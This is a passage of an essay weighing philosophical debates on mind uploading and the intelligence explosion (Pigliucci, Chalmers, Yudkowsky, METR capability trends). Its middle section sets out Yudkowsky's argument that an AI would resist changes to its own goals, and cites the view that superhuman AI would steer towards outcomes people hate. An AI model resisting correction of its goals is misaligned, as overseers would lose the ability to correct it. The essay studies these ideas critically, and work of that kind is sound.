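Pigliucci accepted the first case but said that the rest would not work, since nobody can bring back the dead "unless you are Jesus". Pollock replied that intensive care units routinely do so after several minutes, or even several hours if the body is kept cold. Pigliucci said that such patients were arguably never dead. Pollock then restated his argument without the word "dead". At one moment there is a body with no brain activity, he said, and later there is a conscious person, so what difference does it make if someone moves the body and replaces its atoms in between?

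This time Pigliucci conceded most of the argument. He said that moving the body makes no difference and that one can replace all its atoms if one does it "properly", as nature does. He still insisted that silicon neurons would kill him and that a copy would not be him.

Pollock had therefore shown that a person can survive a complete break in consciousness, which answers a common objection to uploading, that the stream of experience stops. But none of his cases is equivalent to teleportation. A body exists throughout, even on the way to Idaho, whereas only information travels to Mars. His closest case is replacing all the atoms at once, which amounts to destroying a body and building another in the same place, and Pigliucci had said that this might not preserve a person. None of the four cases replaces the brain with a different material, either.

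Pollock also argued that nobody can tell from their own experience whether they are the person who went to sleep last night or a new person with the same memories. He therefore suspected that the question was a mistake, though he described his opinions as "strongly stated, loosely held". But the question could still have an answer even if nobody can tell what it is, just as a perfect forgery of a Vermeer is still a forgery even if its owner can't tell by looking.

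### The neglected case

In his 2014 chapter *Mind uploading*, a reply to Chalmers, Pigliucci still held that uploading duplicates a person rather than preserving them. John Danaher objected in his commentary that Pigliucci ignored gradual uploading, the case Chalmers relied on.

The omission matters because gradual uploading seems to meet both of Pigliucci's conditions. Dave's memories and character continue from month to month, and his brain follows an unbroken path through space and time while its parts change. Pigliucci's usual answer, that silicon neurons would kill the patient, doesn't apply if we suppose that the operation works. He said in 2011 that survival "may also require biological continuity", which would mean that Dave doesn't survive even a successful operation, but he gave no separate reason for thinking so.

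He could instead have accepted gradual uploading and rejected the sudden kind. If you replace a ship's planks over several years, you would naturally say you still have the same ship, whereas a duplicate built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers thinks this is the pessimist's best reply to the gradual argument. But if uploading Dave over a month preserves him and uploading him in an instant does not, the process must stop preserving him at some speed in between, and there is no obvious place to draw the line. Still, many real distinctions have no sharp boundary, and Chalmers would be happy to upload gradually but is unsure about doing it all at once.

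### Who is the dualist?

Pigliucci and his critics accused each other of dualism. They objected that he distinguished a mind from a perfect simulation of one, and he objected that they thought a mind could leave its brain. An article in The New Atlantis similarly argues that transhumanists such as the roboticist Hans Moravec deny having souls, but always use another word for the same thing when they explain how a person gets into the computer.

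Goldwater's *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (2021) gives a more careful version of Pigliucci's charge. As a child, Goldwater was puzzled that his father's fax machine could send a sheet of paper down a telephone line and still have the paper afterwards. The machine was sending instructions for marking another sheet. Uploading works the same way, so Goldwater argues that a person can be uploaded only if the person is the information and not the brain that stores it.

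That would make a person an abstract object, more like a novel than a painting. A novel survives the burning of its manuscript if other copies exist, but a painting is lost when its canvas burns, however good the reproductions are. Goldwater does not say whether people are like novels, but he points out that the leading theories of personal identity treat people as particular things. Even the theory that identity depends on memory does this, though one might expect it to favour uploading. If people are like novels, "two originals" makes sense after all, because two copies of *Emma* contain one novel.

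But believing that a person is like a novel is not dualism in the traditional sense. A novel is not a nonphysical substance inside the paper, and it can't exist without paper, a screen or a reader's memory. Pigliucci is not a dualist about survival either, since the path a body takes through space is a physical fact, like its weight.

Goldwater's choice between abstract objects and particular things may also leave out particular activities, which can continue on different physical objects. Two players can adjourn a game of chess, write down the position and finish the same game on another board a week later. If a mind is an activity, as Pigliucci said, it might be able to move from a brain to a computer in the same way. But this raises Dave's problem again, because two other pairs of players could both continue from the written position, and it would then be hard to say which pair was finishing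 the original game.

### How close is uploading?

Pigliucci later discussed the subject on an IAI panel, *Should we upload our consciousness to machines?*, with Anders Sandberg, who had co-written a 2008 roadmap for emulating whole brains.

Scientists can already slice and map very small brains, which is the first step of destructive uploading. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

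A wiring diagram is also not an emulation, because it does not show how each neuron behaves. Researchers have built a computer model from the fly's wiring that correctly predicts many of the neurons involved in tasting sugar and starting to feed. The model gives every neuron the same simple electrical rule and does not learn, so it could not preserve even a fly's memories.

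## Is the intelligence explosion a scientific claim?

An intelligence explosion would not require uploaded people or conscious machines. I. J. Good, who proposed the idea in 1965, defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could start a chain of ever better successors. According to Gizmodo, nearly every discussion of the subject includes the passage in which Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He added that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control it.

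In his very short argument, Good gives no reason to think that anyone can build the first machine, or that later steps will be as large as the early ones.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on an earlier paper of his, spells out the missing steps. By AI he means a machine at human level, and by AI+ a machine above it. AI++ is as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

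1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, unless something gets in the way.

Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution has already produced intelligence and that engineers could in principle emulate a brain. For the second, he argues that if people reach human-level AI by a method they can extend, extending it should take them slightly further. The third depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis: if one system is more intelligent than another by some amount δ, the systems it can design will also be more intelligent by δ.

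The argument for an intelligence explosion depends heavily on that thesis. If every generation improves on the last by at least δ, then *n* generations bring a gain of at least *n*δ, which grows without limit as *n* increases. But if the first gain is 10 points and each later one is half the one before, the total never reaches 20. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the possibility of shrinking gains. Chalmers answered that he had stipulated a minimum gain, which resolves the logical objection but leaves open whether real machines would meet that minimum. He admitted that he had no knockdown argument for the thesis and was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

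A teacher in one of his audiences offered a useful analogy. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher, better at teaching than anyone alive, could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects one. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and every pupil still has a human brain. Machine designers can change the "brain", but the proportionality thesis doesn't prove that this is enough for an intelligence explosion.

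### Pigliucci's objections

Pigliucci heard Chalmers give an early version of the argument in New York in 2009 and attacked it on his blog the next day. He took Chalmers to be extrapolating from the growth of computing power to a future explosion of intelligence, and his first complaint was that extending a trend is a bad way to predict anything unless you understand what causes it. When he raised this after the talk, Chalmers denied having used the word "extrapolation", but the several colleagues Pigliucci then asked all said that he had.

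The philosopher Richard Brown, in *The Singularity, Again*, could not remember whether Chalmers had used the word but was sure that the argument did not depend on it. The argument, which does not rely on a graph of computing speed, is that a blind, dumb process of evolution produced human intelligence, so people should be able to do at least as well. If they do it by a method that can go further, such as guided artificial evolution, small steps will take them to AI+, which will be better than they are at designing AI.

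Brown was right about that, but his version has its own weakness. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, two of the commentators on Chalmers's paper, pointed out that the evolution of intelligence might have been an extraordinary fluke. Only planets where it happened have anyone to observe it, so its occurrence here tells us little about how hard it was. Chalmers accepted enough of this to give evolution a secondary role and rely mainly on brain emulation.

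Pigliucci's best objection, and still a good one, was that Chalmers would not define intelligence and spoke instead of an unspecified quantity "G". The later definitions partly answer this, since anyone can see that a person is more intelligent than a mouse. Chalmers also pointed out that the argument still works if you replace "intelligence" with "understanding". But the proportionality thesis compares the sizes of gains, which requires a scale, and nobody has one that covers mice, people and machines far more intelligent than people.

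Pigliucci's point about the burden of proof is harder to judge. He said that Chalmers had offered no positive reasons for his premises and had left it to everyone else to refute them. Anyone who wants us to believe that AI++ is coming does owe us reasons, and Chalmers did give some in writing. Asking people to look into the matter requires much less justification. Chalmers suggested that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it. One of Pigliucci's readers went much further in 2011, saying that sceptics had to show the danger was too unlikely to bother about, a demand that could be made about any imaginable catastrophe.

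Lastly, Pigliucci thought the "defeaters" made the claim empty. Chalmers had apparently let the word cover anything people or nature might do to hinder AI, so the argument amounted to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". In his reply, Chalmers limits defeaters to whatever stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Catastrophes, shortages and a decision not to build a successor all count. If the systems turned out to lack that capacity, however, one of the argument's premises would be false.

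So the claim can fail, but it would be hard to catch it failing. Suppose progress stalls because experiments take too long or chips run short. Chalmers could call that a resource limit and keep his premises. And a deadline of "within centuries" is no use to anyone who wants to check it. (Robin Hanson had the opposite complaint, that the conclusion was too weak to matter because human intelligence is rising anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores go up by about three points a decade, so three centuries would add 90 points, which is AI+ at best.)

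### Would a machine change its goals?

The 2010 debate added little to any of this. MIRI's *Index of Transcripts* (2013) describes it as a conversation "on consciousness and uploading", which fits the viewers' accounts. It did add Pigliucci's suggestion, as one viewer reported it, that an intelligent machine would inspect its own goals and decide to change them. If he was right, a very intelligent machine with a stupid goal might drop that goal.

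Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected a machine to keep its goals, because it would judge any change to them by the goals it already had. He liked to use the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can see that people would die and he doesn't want that. Similarly, a machine built to make paperclips would predict that adopting nobler aims would lead it to make fewer paperclips, so it would leave its aims alone.

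In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, asks the AI researcher Ben Goertzel why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was "stupid" when keeping the goal is a good way to achieve it. Yudkowsky still treated goals as separate from capability in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, a podcast transcript that MIRI published in 2018.

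Pigliucci later supplied an argument for Yudkowsky's side, apparently without noticing. In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, Pigliucci (2013) discussed an essay in which Yudkowsky had claimed that morality is "logic all the way down". Pigliucci objected that neither logic nor physics makes life and consciousness better than paperclips. He thought they are better because of the biology of conscious social animals like us. If so, a machine without our biology could examine its goal indefinitely and find nothing wrong with making paperclips.

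The argument shows that a machine with clear goals has a reason to protect them, but not that it will succeed or that its goals will be clear to begin with. A machine with two incompatible goals has to sacrifice part of at least one, and the result may look a lot like a change of mind. Yudkowsky knew that preserving goals was difficult, because he worked on that problem at the Singularity Institute.

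Yudkowsky's case that AI is dangerous does not depend on whether the machine feels anything. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, treat intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. They think people will build machines that are much better at this than we are and that steer towards outcomes we would hate. A chess program plays to win whether or not it minds losing, so a reader could accept everything Pigliucci said about photosynthesis and still find the book alarming.

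### Kurzweil and the charge of pseudoscience

In April 2011 Pigliucci concluded that Ray Kurzweil was a crank rather than a visionary. One of Kurzweil's charts of accelerating progress contained no data, and another put the Milky Way, the first flowering plants and rock art on a single line leading to the transistor. Pigliucci doubted that anyone could measure "technological change" as a whole, and he rejected Kurzweil's claim that biological evolution is accelerating too. Kurzweil also described a final epoch in which the universe "wakes up", and he had predicted in 2005 that computers would disappear into our clothing by 2010.

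Pigliucci finished with an argument he hoped was decisive. The physicist Enrico Fermi once asked why, if the galaxy is full of intelligent life, we haven't seen any. Pigliucci asked a similar question about the singularity. Since nothing suggests that it has to start on Earth, why hasn't a singularity somewhere else already woken up the universe? He called this the "Pigliucci paradox".

One reader replied that any answer to Fermi's paradox also answers Pigliucci's, but only some do. Aliens who never leave home would answer Fermi but not Pigliucci, who pointed out that a universe that had woken up would be hard to miss. If technological civilisations are extremely rare, nobody else has been around to start a singularity, which would resolve both paradoxes. Pigliucci's paradox is also aimed at Kurzweil's last epoch, in which the universe wakes up. An intelligence explosion on a distant planet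 might produce minds far beyond human level without doing anything we could see from here, although people who expect superintelligent machines to spread across the galaxy still need to explain why we haven't seen any.

Pollock enjoyed the attack on Kurzweil but objected to anyone who thought it had refuted "the more coherent singularity scenarios by proxy". The mistake was easy to make, and John Horgan admitted in Scientific American that he had wrongly assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil before interviewing him in 2008. Pigliucci answered that all three versions of the singularity seemed "nuts", but he gave no argument for this.

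Later in the thread, Pigliucci was more specific and listed three claims he rejected: that a mind's material doesn't matter, that the singularity will happen very soon, and that it will be a runaway process. Good's argument depends only on the last. Against that claim, Pigliucci said that AI might or might not be able to design better AI and that there were "very likely" limits. Yudkowsky also thought there were limits, but very far above human intelligence. Pigliucci called it uncontroversial that human intelligence can be improved upon. By this point their main disagreement was an ordinary factual one about how far and how fast improvement could go.

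Even so, in the January 2013 post on morality, Pigliucci called the singularity and related ideas "borderline pseudoscience". He made the remark in passing and gave no criteria, but he published some that year in *Philosophy of Pseudoscience*, a collection he edited with Maarten Boudry. There he rates fields by how much empirical support they have and how well developed their theory is. Particle physics rates high on both and astrology low on both. He places a group of quasi-sciences between them, including evolutionary psychology and SETI, the search for signals from alien civilisations.

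By that standard, the intelligence explosion did poorly in 2013. Its theory was a few informal arguments, and its only evidence was indirect. But it had more in common with SETI than with astrology. Its supporters published it where critics could respond, and by Chalmers's count seven of the 26 commentaries were wholeheartedly sceptical. It was fair to call the idea "borderline", and "speculation" would have been a fairer label than "pseudoscience".

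### An attempt to make it measurable

Yudkowsky himself tried to improve matters in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report that recasts Good's idea as a question about returns on investment. If a mind puts a certain amount of thinking into improving itself, how much extra thinking does it get back? If the returns are high enough, each improvement makes the next one possible, but if they fall off quickly, the process gradually stops, like McDermott's shrinking series.

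Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the past. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people have been to the moon, so he argued that the returns on better brains did not drop sharply between apes and humans. He also considered how chess programs had improved as computers got faster. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because many different curves fit the same few facts, and the evidence from human evolution suffers from the fluke problem that Shulman and Bostrom described. He proposed that each side write down its curves and state which ones history has already ruled out. That is about as much as Pigliucci could have asked for, though the last section of the report still calls the whole subject "an open problem".

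The problem was still open in 2021, when Yudkowsky argued about it with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky defended recursive self-improvement as a useful abstraction, while Ngo thought it was at least messier to apply to the real world than Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky said that people use the demand for successful advance predictions as an excuse to reject evolutionary psychology too, and that we have only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings. Pigliucci would probably have accepted the comparison with evolutionary psychology, given how he had classified that field.

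### The evidence by the end of 2026

In 2009 Pigliucci took AI's poor record as a sign that human intelligence might not be algorithmic in the way computer programs are. That record is no longer poor. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis undercut most of Pigliucci's argument from AI's failures.

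METR's measure also provides part of the scale Pigliucci said was missing. It covers mostly software tasks, so it does not measure intelligence in general, but building AI is largely software work, and Good's argument depends on the ability to build AI.

The doubling time has shortened since METR's original estimate of about seven months, in March 2025. It would shorten in this way at the start of an intelligence explosion, as AI sped up its own development, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. But investment has also risen sharply over the same period. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon was heading for $725 billion in 2026, up 77% in a year. That much extra hardware would be expected to speed up progress even if no model had ever helped to build another, and we cannot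 separate the two causes using time horizons alone. Pigliucci's warning about extending a trend without knowing its cause applies here better than it did to Chalmers.

There is less evidence of self-improvement without human direction. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". This is real design work of a kind that could make AI itself more efficient. But people checked and simplified the result, and the algorithm did not produce a better AI model. In the same month the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction, which implies that it was not yet doing so.

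People may also decide to slow the process down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Such a delay would be a defeater in Chalmers's terms, and if progress then slowed, nobody could tell whether the proportionality thesis had been wrong.

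In 2011, one of Pigliucci's readers objected that however fast a machine thinks, it still has to build and test prototypes, so science and engineering can progress only as fast as the tests. Yudkowsky had already argued in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*, that people waste most of the evidence they get and that a much better mind would need far fewer experiments. AI research also has an advantage over fields such as fusion research because its experiments run on computers. But training a large model ties up scarce chips for weeks or months, and thinking harder does not make the chips run faster.

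Ordinary programming already shows something like this bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (reported in MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Other steps were evidently holding releases back too. The study can't show how much of the remaining delay would disappear if AI took over those steps, since people were still doing many of them.
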